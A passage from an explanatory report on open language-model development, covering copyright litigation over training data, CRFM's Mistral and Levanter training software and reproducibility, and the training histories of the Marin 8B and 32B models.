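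But authors only began to sue over language models in the summer of 2023, so Anthropic was in little danger before then. Counted from that summer, the gap shrinks to about fourteen months for Anthropic and eight for MosaicML. Authors also sued Apple and Salesforce, which had both named their data sources, a year after they sued Anthropic. Because there are so few cases, and authors' lawyers presumably prefer rich defendants, the dates are weak evidence. The two rulings on DBRX are better evidence because they involved the same company, authors and judge.

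Secrecy didn't reduce what Anthropic eventually paid either. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training its models on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, mostly from sites far larger than Books3. It settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Judge Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

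Meta, by contrast, had named Books3 in the LLaMA paper, and the authors who sued the company in July 2023 quoted the passage. Meta has done better in court so far. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that its training was fair use, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge* quotes his warning that the ruling did not make Meta's use of copyrighted material lawful in general. The case continues on another legal theory, according to the National Law Review.

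Developers of every kind continue to face copyright suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 by late August 2026, and Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* has since reported three against the companies behind Grok.

Companies nevertheless appear to have concluded that they should publish less. In its Llama 2 paper, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources. The paper appeared less than two weeks after the authors sued, probably too soon for the suit to be the reason. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, wrote in June 2025 that lawsuits had hardly changed where companies got their data but had made them much less open about it. She also wrote that researchers at some companies blamed the suits for preventing them from releasing work.

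Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for open data. Lawyers see the evidence in discovery, usually under confidentiality orders. Even in Breyer's public order on DBRX, the court blacked out the passages about what Databricks had allegedly copied. An author may get compensation, but a safety researcher trying to trace a model's behaviour to its training data learns almost nothing.

### Licensed text and disclosure laws

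Some later projects tried to avoid the legal risk of publishing their data by using only text they had a clear right to share. In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, such as government documents, old books and openly licensed code. They trained two 7B models on it, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. These performed about as well as Meta's first two 7B Llama models, which had used similar amounts of computation. Both were well behind Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Openly licensed text can therefore replace Books3 in training at the scale of those 2023 Llama models, but it isn't clear that there is enough of it for the largest models.

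Open licences are not always reliable, since people sometimes upload other people's work under them. Most fully open projects have also only partly avoided copyrighted text. Ai2 took the books in Dolma from Project Gutenberg, where copyright has expired, but Dolma is still mostly web pages, as is the training data of Marin's models. Most web pages are under copyright, so these projects depend on how courts rule on fair use.

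New laws could narrow the gap between open and closed developers by making both disclose something about their training data. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must publish a summary of their training content on a standard form, naming the large public datasets they used and listing the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small companies face a lighter rule. The act exempts most open-source developers from some of its other paperwork, but they still have to publish the summary.

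California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets that names the sources or owners and states whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material.

An honest summary under either law would give authors the name of a dataset to look into, roughly as MosaicML's table did. That would not have been enough for Thiel, who needed the links themselves. Neither law requires developers to publish those links.

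## Levanter: training software that repeats a run exactly

Two training runs with the same data, code and settings can produce different models, because small differences arise during computation. Publishing the training data is therefore not enough to let others repeat a run. Researchers at Stanford's CRFM were working on this problem before RedPajama existed. Their first attempt, in 2021, was a training program called Mistral, unrelated to the French AI company.

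### What went wrong with Mistral

Stanford CRFM (2021) thought that existing projects focused more on producing a useful model than on studying how training works, so its team trained ten copies of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released in 2019. Five were the Small size, with 124 million parameters, and five were Medium, with 355 million. The team trained all ten on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for 400,000 steps. Each had its own random seed, the number that initializes a random-number generator and so determines, among other things, a model's starting weights. The team saved 610 checkpoints per model and published its logs, including those of failed runs. The checkpoints took up 22 terabytes, too much to host cheaply, so at first the public could download only a small subset and had to request the rest.

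Many of the runs crashed. Judging from the logs, the problem appeared to be in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones by multiplying two lists of numbers and adding up the products. The team was using fp16, the number format that later caused problems for RedPajama, and the sums grew past 65,504, the largest number it can hold. The crashes happened at a different point in each run and more often in the larger models. They stopped when the team used 32-bit numbers.

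Other researchers suggested changing the settings, so the team tried different learning rates, optimizer settings and amounts of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. None of these helped. The team found the answer in other people's code. EleutherAI's GPT-Neo relied on a Google library that switched to 32-bit numbers by default for this one calculation. Nvidia's Megatron-LM did the same and also divided one of the two lists by the layer number, to keep the values small deep inside the model.

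Stanford CRFM added both fixes to Mistral, with a switch to turn them off, and complained that other groups had had no warning of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper did not mention which number format it used. GPT-Neo's finished weights would not have helped either, because the trick was in the training code. The team was also not sure that it had solved the problem completely. Some finished runs had ended with an unusually low loss scale (the factor by which fp16 training multiplies the loss), which suggested that they might still have hidden flaws.

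### Why identical runs differ

In June 2023 CRFM released a successor called Levanter. Hall, Zhou and Liang promised in *Levanter* that the software would be "bitwise deterministic", meaning that the same configuration gives the same numbers down to the last binary digit, which most training programs don't manage.

Random numbers are the most obvious reason two training runs differ. Training programs use them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and sometimes to switch off parts of the model at random during training. Fixing the seed helps, but many programs draw all their random numbers from one shared generator, so a single extra draw changes every number after it.

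The data can also arrive in a different order. Several processors usually prepare the text at once, and if the program uses each piece as soon as it is ready, the order depends on which processor finishes first. Interruptions make this worse. Cloud companies rent out spare machines cheaply but can take them back at any moment, and a program that restarts on another machine may skip some text, read some of it twice or lose its place in its sequence of random numbers.

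The last cause is rounding. A 32-bit number holds only about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 99,999,999 to 100,000,000. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

The errors in real training are usually far smaller than this. But each training step adds up a huge number of values and starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit can grow over thousands of steps.

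Rounding doesn't make results differ between runs as long as the order of operations stays the same. Thinking Machines' article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave identical results each time.

Levanter uses XLA, a compiler that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. OpenXLA, the project behind XLA, identifies two ways in which the order of additions can change on GPUs. First, XLA can time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest. The timings differ by millionths of a second, so a slightly warmer chip can lead XLA to choose a version that adds in a different order. Second, even with the same version, thousands of small processes may add their results to a shared total as they finish, and they don't always finish in the same order. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training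 and Reproducibility* confirms that several common GPU operations vary in this way by default, even with a fixed seed.

### How Levanter repeats a run

Levanter runs on JAX, a Google library for numerical computing in which each function that needs random numbers receives an explicit key. The same key always produces the same numbers, so an extra random draw in one part of the program need not affect the rest.

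Levanter splits the training text into tokens once and stores the result. Hall and colleagues designed this store to be the same whichever machines prepare it. Training can begin as soon as the first part is ready. According to *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), Levanter can also fetch the batch for any given step directly, regardless of how often the run has restarted.

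To let an interrupted run resume, Levanter saves checkpoints containing the weights, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the state of the optimizer, which typically includes running averages of earlier corrections. Levanter's *Switching Hardware Mid-Training Run* gives 15 minutes as the default interval between saves. Suppose the last save was at step 5,000 and Google takes the machines back at step 5,300. Levanter loads the checkpoint on new machines of the same kind, fetches the batch for the next step and repeats the 300 steps since the save. The losses should exactly match those already in the log, and the run then continues as it would have without the interruption.

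Levanter leaves the order of additions to the compiler and the chip. A run still repeats exactly on Google's TPUs as long as the new machines have the same configuration as the old ones. Levanter also records the exact version of the code, the settings and the installed packages so that others can set up the same run.

As a demonstration, Hall and colleagues plotted the loss of a run they had stopped and resumed several times on different groups of TPUs. The curves lay exactly on top of each other. Any serious drift would have been visible, though a graph can't show whether the numbers agree to the last digit.

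Exact repetition is most useful when something goes wrong. A sudden rise in the loss might come from a bug, a strange batch of text, the state of the optimizer or bad luck. With Levanter, a researcher can go back to the checkpoint before the spike and replay the steps to reproduce it. She can then skip a suspicious batch and see whether the spike disappears. With software that doesn't repeat runs exactly, the spike might disappear on a rerun even if she kept the batch.

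She should still be careful about the conclusion, because skipping any batch slightly changes all the later numbers, and that alone might prevent a spike. She could check this by skipping a few harmless batches instead. If the spike still occurs each time and disappears only without the suspicious batch, the evidence against that batch is much stronger.

### Named tensors

Levanter's second aim was readable code. A model's data is stored in tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, called axes. Most programs refer to axes by position, such as first or last, so the programmer has to remember which axis holds the examples and which holds their features. The Levanter team built a library, Haliax, that gives each axis a name.

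Hall and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model that makes 128 predictions and compares them with 128 correct answers. In ordinary code, a shortened version looks like this:

```
predictions = x @ W                      # 128 rows, 1 column
error = mean((predictions - answers)**2) # answers: a plain list of 128
```

The code runs without an error message but gives the wrong result. Because the two shapes differ, the library subtracts every answer from every prediction, producing a table of 128 × 128 differences. Averaging then hides the mistake. Suppose there are only two examples, and the predictions, 1 and 3, match the correct answers. The average squared error should be zero, but the code computes the differences 0, −2, 2 and 0, squares them and reports an average of 2.

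With Haliax, the programmer writes:

```
predictions = hax.dot(Feature, x, W)     # one axis, named Batch
error = hax.mean((predictions - answers)**2, axis=Batch)
```

Both tensors now have an axis called Batch, so the library matches each prediction with its own answer. Hall and colleagues write that they each lost several days to this bug, as did many people they spoke to.

Readable code matters because exact repetition can't catch this kind of mistake. Someone who reruns the faulty program will get the same wrong result, perhaps to the last digit, and may take the agreement as confirmation. They have to find the mistake by reading the code, which is easier when the code states which axes it combines. Named axes don't help when the idea behind an experiment is mistaken, however. An outsider may also have to learn JAX and Haliax before checking a Levanter experiment, whereas Mistral had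 used Hugging Face's software partly because most language researchers already knew it.

Levanter also uses the names to divide a model among many chips. The programmer can specify the division in about ten lines of code, separate from the description of the model, so a reader can follow the mathematics without working through how the chips communicate. Levanter doesn't seem to be much slower as a result. In tests on Google's TPUs, models of 345 million to 65 billion parameters used 35% to 54% of the chips' theoretical capacity. MosaicML's training software, on different hardware, generally reached 45% to 55%.

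During training, Levanter can also show which parts of a text sample are easy to predict by colouring each token according to the probability the model gave it. Hall and colleagues used this display on a new dataset and found passages that repeated the same template with a few words changed, which wasted training time. The loss curve alone would have made such a dataset look good, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

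### When the numbers change

The promise of identical numbers holds only while the hardware and software stay the same.

| Situation | What Levanter's developers promise |
|---|---|
| Restart on TPUs of the same type and number | Identical numbers |
| Restart on a different number of host machines | Training continues, but the numbers may differ |
| Training on GPUs with default settings | No guarantee of identical numbers |
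| Training on GPUs with an extra compiler setting | Identical numbers |
| Move from GPUs to TPUs during a run | The loss continues smoothly |

The number of machines matters because each chip adds up its own share of a batch before the chips combine their totals. With 64 chips instead of 32, the same numbers are grouped differently, which changes the rounding. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, written for its own training software, warns that new library versions can have the same effect. Levanter's list of packages therefore helps only while the old versions are available and still work on the machines being used.

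Exact repetition also slows training on GPUs, which gives developers who pay for thousands of them a reason not to use it. Levanter's *Getting Started on GPU* identifies the setting that enables it. According to OpenXLA, a setting of this type makes the compiler avoid some of the fastest operations and stop with an error if it can't find a repeatable version of an operation.

Kilaru and Hall make a stronger claim than Levanter's documentation does. They write that Marin 8B, the Marin project's first model, kept "bit-for-bit reproducibility" although the team moved it between two generations of TPU during training. They most likely mean that each stretch of the run was repeatable on the hardware it had used. The two generations probably wouldn't give identical results, since even changing the number of host machines can break reproducibility. If so, repeating the whole run exactly would require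 both kinds of chip, the same number of each, and a switch at the same step.

A complete repeat is rarely necessary, though. An auditor with the right machines could pick two neighbouring checkpoints, replay the steps between them and compare the weights, but only if the developer has published full checkpoints rather than weights alone. A match would be strong evidence that the developer had used the published code and data for that part of the run.

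### Repeating a run and testing a finding

A successful repeat shows that the published recipe produces the published model, but not that a discovery about that model holds for any other. To test that, researchers have to change something, such as the seed or the dataset, and see whether they find the same thing. This is usually called replication, and it is stronger evidence for a general claim. A repeat also copies every mistake. For example, Levanter's original method of shuffling data was poor enough to disturb the last phase of Marin 32B's training, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), and an exact repeat would have shuffled the data just as badly.

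Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) used all ten Mistral models to test whether models trained from different seeds develop the same neurons. A neuron is a small unit inside the model that outputs a number for each token. One neuron, for example, responded almost only when the previous token contained a comma. If the same neurons appear in every model, researchers who work out what a neuron does in one model can apply the result to the others.

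For each neuron in one model, the researchers searched the other four models of the same size for the neuron whose outputs correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the correlation obtained from random mixtures of neurons and counted a neuron as universal if more than 0.5 remained. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a GPT-2 Medium model met this threshold. The researchers admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the result is striking because the models shared their design and training data.

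An exact repeat of one model would have been useless for this study, because every neuron would have matched its copy perfectly and a researcher might have concluded that all of them were universal. The share of universal neurons was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small, more than three times the share in GPT-2 Medium. It was 1.26% in a small model from EleutherAI's Pythia family, which was trained on a different dataset. The finding that few neurons recur therefore held across both datasets, but the exact share depends on the model.

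Researchers were still using the Mistral models four years after their release. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared the five Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. They reported that more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This comparison required both the different seeds and the saved checkpoints, which a developer who releases only one model's final weights does not provide.

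### Levanter inside Marin

Marin used Levanter to train its 8B and 32B models. Google lists repeatable restarts among the features that mattered most in the 32B run, which moved from one generation of TPU to another. Marin's *Levanter*, the description of the current software package, says the team now develops it inside Marin's main code repository instead of separately. The introduction still states that Levanter offers bitwise determinism, but the feature list limits this claim to TPUs.

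That restriction became more important in 2026, when Marin turned to Nvidia GPUs for its 535B model. Partway through the run, the team also changed how the chips exchange data, as Dial records. Very few other groups could afford to repeat the run exactly, which would take a cluster of the same design, repeatable versions of every GPU operation and the same change at the same step.

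## Marin 8B: an open lab's method and first model

Marin's first goal was to match Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a fully open one. Hall recalls that this seemed audacious when he and Liang started the project in 2024. Google then gave them access to 512 TPU v5e cores, far more computing power than they had before. They announced Marin on 19 May 2025, along with the finished Marin 8B, which scored slightly higher than Meta's model on most tests. During development, the team changed the training data, learning rate, batch size and chips, and published its reasons and mistakes.

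*Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes Marin's purpose as finding and spreading the "process knowledge" needed to build frontier AI, such as which settings failed at first and why a team dropped a dataset. Researchers can't recover this knowledge from a model's weights, and often can't recover it from the training data and final code either.

### From a question to a public record

Marin keeps its experiments on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. A contributor first opens an issue, a numbered public page, and describes the question there. She writes the experiment as a program, and others review it. While the program runs, anyone can watch the loss and other measurements on public charts. She then writes up the result, whether or not the idea worked.

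Marin's *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* sets out a plan to compare four data mixes for the last phase of Marin 8B's training on three measures: loss on Paloma (a collection of texts from many sources), loss on example conversations, and accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects). In the plan, the team acknowledges that its earlier tests had not carefully controlled for the effect of changing the data during a run. Naming the measures made it harder for the team to pick whichever one favoured its preferred mix, though the plan doesn't state what to do if the measures rank the mixes differently.

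Many experiments found nothing useful. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, an index with one-line conclusions, includes three tests of text converted to Markdown, a simple format for headings, tables and formulas. The conclusion for all three was "No major improvement compared to control." The team included this text in the final mix anyway, partly because it had noticed an earlier version of the model was worse at Markdown than Llama. Someone who saw only the final recipe might assume the text had improved results in testing.

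A Marin experiment is a chain of steps, such as downloading text, filtering it, splitting it into tokens and training a model. Marin's *Executor framework* describes the lab's original system, in which each step saves its output in a separate folder. The folder's name contains a hash, a short code computed from the step's marked settings and everything the step depends on. Suppose a researcher raises the cutoff of a quality filter from 0.25 to 0.30. The filtered text gets a new folder, and so do the tokens and the model made from it, so she can't train on the old text by accident. Anyone can also trace the model back to the raw data.

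By the middle of 2026 Marin had replaced this system, because changing a single setting moved every later result to a new address and the addresses were hard to read. According to Marin's *Lazy artifacts*, folder names now consist of a plain name and a version date. The software still computes a hash, but if it doesn't match the saved one, the software only warns the user and uses the old files. A researcher who raised the cutoff to 0.30, forgot to change the date and didn't act on the warning would keep training on text filtered at 0.25.

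The public record also has gaps. Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")* describes an important phase of the 8B run, but some of its charts come from a private project and outsiders cannot see them.

Outsiders can also take part through the speedrun, a competition to find the fastest way of training a model to a given quality. Marin took the idea from the nanogpt speedrun, in which programmers race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips (METR, 2026). Entrants can test a claim that a new method is more efficient by posting a result on a leaderboard for others to try to beat, though a method that saves time on a small model won't necessarily do so on a large one. For METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, such contests are also useful because the history of entries gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took.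 Researchers can therefore compare AI agents with people on a real research task.

### Five phases, none of them planned

The team did not know the best recipe for an 8B model, so it started with the data it had and expected to improve the mix as it went. It called this the "Tootsie" process, after the Tootsie Roll, a sweet whose makers work some of the previous day's batch into each new one. According to Marin's retrospective on the run, it divides into five phases, which the team named after animals and identified only afterwards:

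| Phase | Tokens read (trillions) | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | 92.6% DCLM Baseline (web text), 6.1% code, 1.3% mathematics and science |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | Same as Kestrel |
| Jellyfish | 3.78 to 4.78 | 70% more strictly filtered web text and code, 30% hand-picked sources |
| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Nemotron-CC (web text) and code |
| Starling | 11.1 to 12.75 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% hand-picked sources and code |

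DCLM Baseline came out of a project for comparing ways to filter web text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a common pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a set of 53 tests, so they could filter the pool in different ways, train models by the same procedure and see whose text worked best. Filtering with a trained model proved key to building a good dataset. Marin's team chose DCLM Baseline because it was then the best public dataset on standard benchmarks.

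The team copied the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B, which had a good record and which existing software could already run. Many developers lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so they have to decide the run's length in advance. Marin's team didn't know how long it would have the chips, so it held the rate high and lowered it briefly every 10,000 steps to see how good the model would be if training ended there. The peak rate, 0.001, was about three times that of OLMo 2 7B. Li and colleagues had recommended twice Marin's rate, but Marin's training became unstable at that level.

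After 200,000 steps, Hall worried that the test losses were hardly improving, so the team made these brief cooldowns twice as long and half as frequent. The loss then fell on web text and Wikipedia but rose on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The rise came from how the texts ended, although it looked as if the model was getting worse at informal language. Some of the test texts ended with a space, which the training texts did not, and the longer cooldown had made the model assign a lower probability to that ending. Outsiders can check this explanation because both sets of texts are public.

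Ocelot began when Google offered a larger group of TPUs of a different generation. To keep the new chips busy, the team tripled the batch size from about 4 million to 12 million tokens. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the weights, which allows bigger steps, so the team multiplied the learning rate by the square root of three, to 0.0017.

Hall found two mistakes around this time, one of them in the position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the text. The model was still using Llama 2's settings, and he switched to Llama 3's mid-run. The loss rose briefly, probably because of the switch, though nobody investigated.

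The other mistake was in a running average of the weights, which the team used to judge the model without lowering the learning rate. The correct update after each step is:

average ← 0.995 × average + 0.005 × current weights

Averaging the weights smooths out the jitter of roughly the last 200 steps. Hall got the direction wrong, presumably by swapping the two factors. That would have made the "average" almost identical to the current weights, which fits his observation that the early test results for the two hardly differed. After he fixed it, the averaged model did better by a nearly constant 0.015 bits per byte of text. This error affected only the measurements, unlike the outdated position settings, which had been part of the model for 2.7 trillion tokens.

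### When better text lowered the scores

After 3.78 trillion tokens of training, the run had used about 3.5 trillion tokens of DCLM Baseline, and little fresh text was left. The team decided to finish with a cooldown on better data, as other developers had done. To find out which data was better, it ran short cooldowns on the partly trained model, each with about 70% ordinary text and 30% from a candidate source.

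Replacing almost a third of the web text with "high-quality" text such as scientific papers or Wikipedia made the model better at predicting similar text but, contrary to what the team wanted, worse on benchmark tasks. Marin's explanation is that the web contains many quizzes and worked questions, which help a model pick up a task from a few examples. Papers and encyclopaedias contain few, so the replacement left less of this material in the training data.

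Marin then added FLAN, a Google collection of tasks written out as instructions and answers. A mix of 70% ordinary text, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text gave the best results, and both the loss and the task scores improved for most sources. This only partly supports Marin's explanation, because 30% FLAN without the high-quality text also did worse than ordinary text. That mix should have done well if missing practice questions were the whole problem. FLAN's repetitive templates may be one reason for its poor result.

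Repeating good text many times did not help either. In Marin's *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch*, the team trained 1.4B models on 42 billion tokens from Stack Exchange. The more selective version of the data had only 1.26 billion tokens, so training repeated it about 33 times. Lower-quality text with fewer repetitions did better on every measure.

The team left FLAN out of the Jellyfish cooldown, despite its own results, because it distrusted the templates. It also left out most of the machine-written mathematics that Ai2 had used for OLMo 2, an omission it later called a mistake. The model scored 65.3% on MMLU, ahead of OLMo 2 7B (63.9%) and a little behind Llama (66.4%), but only 50.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In short follow-up runs, adding the missing mathematics raised GSM8K to 61.1%, while FLAN left MMLU almost unchanged. Marin's *Tootsie 8B dessert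 v1 ("zircon-badger")* records that one of these runs used too much FLAN and left out many of the mathematics sets by accident.

The run could have ended with Jellyfish, but the team still had its chips and had gained a new source of text, Nemotron-CC. The team raised the learning rate back to its peak over 2,000 steps while mixing the old data with the new. It expected a large loss spike. The loss did jump, but soon settled slightly below its level before the cooldown. This phase, Phoenix, accounted for half of the run's tokens.

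When time ran short again, the team began Starling, a second cooldown that included FLAN, the mathematics sets, the Markdown text, and a new set of science questions that a language model had written from web pages. The team admits that it decided more or less arbitrarily how often to repeat each hand-picked source.

### A loss that crept upward

While Phoenix was running, the team also investigated why the Jellyfish model was bad at following instructions. It had fine-tuned the model on example conversations with a recipe that worked well for Llama 3 and OLMo. One possible reason for the poor result was that the cooldown had ended too early. Its final learning rate, 0.00017, was closer to the highest rate in OLMo 2's training than to the lowest.

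Marin's *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon* documents the first test of this idea, under issue 898. Starting from the Jellyfish model, the team lowered the learning rate by another factor of ten over about 100 billion tokens. The loss fell for most of the run, then began to rise slowly when the rate reached about 0.000022. A bad batch or an unstable run usually causes a sudden jump instead. Lowering the rate further made the loss worse. The team suspected weight decay, which might dominate when the other corrections are tiny, but neither turning it off nor resetting the optimizer made a difference. The fine-tuned model was slightly better than before but still poor. The write-up ends without an explanation and has a placeholder where a link to the fine-tuning results should be.

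In the second attempt, issue 916, the team hypothesized that the model got worse when the learning rate fell too low. They stopped the cooldown at 0.00003 and added a little FLAN and some example conversations. Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill* reports that the loss rose at about the same point as before, or even slightly earlier, so the hypothesis was wrong.

The team then repeated the run while recording the size of the weights and of their corrections in each part of the model. This showed that the output layer was growing out of control. The output layer gives every possible next token a score x, which the model converts into a probability:

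pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(xⱼ)

Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities. With two possible tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The ordinary loss therefore does nothing to stop all the scores from drifting upwards together. A common remedy, called z-loss, adds a small penalty:

penalty = 0.0001 × (ln Z)²

The penalty is about 0.0005 for the first pair of scores and about 1.05 for the second, which is probably larger than the loss itself. In Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, a rerun with this penalty kept the output layer under control, and the loss no longer crept up. The charts also showed that the output layer had started to grow well before the loss began to rise, which had made the cause hard to find.

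Developers normally use the z-loss penalty to prevent sudden instability. Marin's team had left it out because the run was stable, but added it for Starling and has used it by default since. How the penalty works is still not entirely clear. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* compared smaller models trained from scratch with and without it, and found no difference in loss or test scores. Surprisingly, the penalty made the output layer larger, while a layer just before it shrank.

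None of this fully explained the poor fine-tuning. A team member found that a much higher learning rate during fine-tuning solved many of the problems, so the fault lay at least partly in the fine-tuning recipe. The team also fixed some bugs in how it formatted the conversations. In *Experiment 950*, the team investigated why Marin's model might need a different recipe from Llama's. It trained three 1.4B models on a trillion tokens each, with different learning-rate schedules, and fine-tuned each one four times. The models ended with similar losses, but the one that had spent longest at a high learning rate had the largest weights and the lowest average score on AlpacaEval, a test of an assistant's answers. It averaged 0.57%, compared with 0.88% and 1.10% for the other two.

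The team concluded that training for a long time at a high learning rate produces large weights, which then need larger corrections to change the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. All three models were very poor assistants, and in one of the four rounds the model with the largest weights beat one of the others. The clearest difference in scores was between two models that differed in both schedule and peak rate, so the schedule alone may not explain it.

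### The scores of 2025

The finished base model matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests, with 14 wins and two ties. It also beat OLMo 2 7B on 16. These are some of the scores, in percent, from Marin's description of the model:

| Test | Marin 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 tests | 66.6 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| MMLU (with examples) | 67.6 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| MMLU Pro (harder questions) | 36.5 | 33.3 | 30.6 |
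| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.3 | 32.3 | 26.8 |

The "16 of 19" figure overstates the lead, because the list counts MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, twice each, and one of the wins over Llama was by a tenth of a point. Still, with an average lead of 1.3 points, a very small team using public data had caught up with a model Meta had released less than a year earlier. Both models are far behind what developers can build today.

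Contamination makes the comparison less certain. The Marin team acknowledges that questions from many of these tests appear in DCLM, Nemotron-CC and other sources it used, and that Llama's training data has the same problem. The final cooldown also included GSM8K material, presumably the practice problems published with the test, repeated about ten times. This may account for some of Marin's lead over Llama on that test. Anyone can search Marin's data to measure the overlap, but outsiders have only Meta's own analysis for Llama.

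The assistant version was less successful. It averaged 43.8% on ten tests, compared with 39.8% for Meta's assistant version of Llama and 50.0% for a version fine-tuned by Ai2. Meta's score is misleadingly low because its model got 0.6% on a programming test, apparently for failing to follow the required format. Without that test and one other, Meta's model scored slightly higher than Marin's. Fine-tuning also cut Marin's MMLU score by six points. The team had not trained or tested either version for safety, and warned users to be careful.

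### Repeating a run that kept changing

Kilaru and Hall call the "messy" history of the run a powerful educational tool, but using it to reproduce the model is harder. The switch between TPU generations is one obstacle. Another is that most of the checkpoints Marin released hold averaged weights, so training can't resume from them exactly as it originally did. An outsider would need the full checkpoints, which the team saved every 20,000 steps.

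As with RedPajama's filters, the code is more reliable than the written account. Marin's retrospective gives the increase in batch size at the start of Ocelot as 50% in one place and threefold in another. Only the threefold increase fits the higher learning rate and the later step counts, and the settings in the code for that phase confirm it.

The method is harder to reproduce, because much of it consisted of reacting to events. For example, the team switched to Nemotron-CC because it was running out of DCLM data and the newer dataset had become available. Another team working the same way today would have different data and chips, and would make different choices. It could still copy the habits that made the changes manageable, such as keeping the learning rate high until near the end of training, testing data in short cooldowns and saving checkpoints before each change. Marin reports that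 the recipe "mostly transferred" when it was scaled up to 32 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the method is repeatable, though the same people were using it.

The run also can't show that the changes helped, because the team trained only one 8B model to the end. A plain run on Nemotron-CC, with one cooldown and the correct settings from the start, might have produced a better model. The retrospective supports the more modest conclusion that a team can change the data, batch size and learning rate repeatedly without ruining a model. Testing whether the changes helped would take a second run of about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

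Testing a single decision takes much less compute than training Marin 8B. The three models in Experiment 950 together took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly 4% of what Marin 8B took. Because the team published each change and the reason for it, other researchers can pick one they doubt and test it the same way on smaller models.

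## Marin 32B: a failing run repaired in public

Marin's team trained its next model, with 32 billion parameters, mainly over the summer of 2025. According to Google, a single engineer kept the run going on most days. The team reused the Marin 8B recipe, took the model's dimensions from Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, and kept the architecture of Meta's Llama 3. The model's loss kept jumping during training, which the team had little reason to expect because the 8B run and a trial with a 70B model had both been stable.

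### Remedies that did not work

For about 70,000 steps the loss fell back quickly after each spike, and the model stayed well ahead of Marin 8B for the same amount of computation. The team still tried to stop the spikes by limiting how much a single step could change the weights.

The team started with the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The gradient's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Marin's software already shrank any gradient with a norm above 1.0, but typical norms were about 0.2, and larger ones often came just before a spike. Around step 56,400 the team lowered the limit to 0.2, which would shrink a gradient with a norm of 0.8 to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, but the spikes continued.

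The optimizer rescales the gradient before it changes the weights, so limiting the gradient doesn't directly limit the size of the update. At about step 72,200 the team added a limit on the update itself. The software tracked the size of the last 128 updates and shrank any new one that exceeded their average by more than two standard deviations. This may have made the spikes milder, but the team accidentally switched the limit off for a few thousand steps between 74,000 and 80,000, just as the problem was getting worse. Luca Soldaini, a researcher on OLMo, suggested skipping oversized updates altogether, as OLMo's software did, but that did not fix the run either.

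The large updates may have been the start of each spike rather than its cause. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, looked for early warnings of spikes in the training of its largest model. The gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, close enough that the signal could be part of the spike.

K2-Horizon's developers also found that spikes continued late into the runs that held the learning rate at its peak. In their previous model, whose learning rate fell throughout, most spikes came in the first 40% of training (*K2-V2*, 2025). Marin also held its learning rate high, as it had for the 8B model, which may have prolonged the spikes.

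Near step 80,000, the loss jumped and then settled at a higher level than before. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* (2025) calls this the "Bad Spike", although the rise was small in absolute terms. Skipping the step that triggered it did not help.

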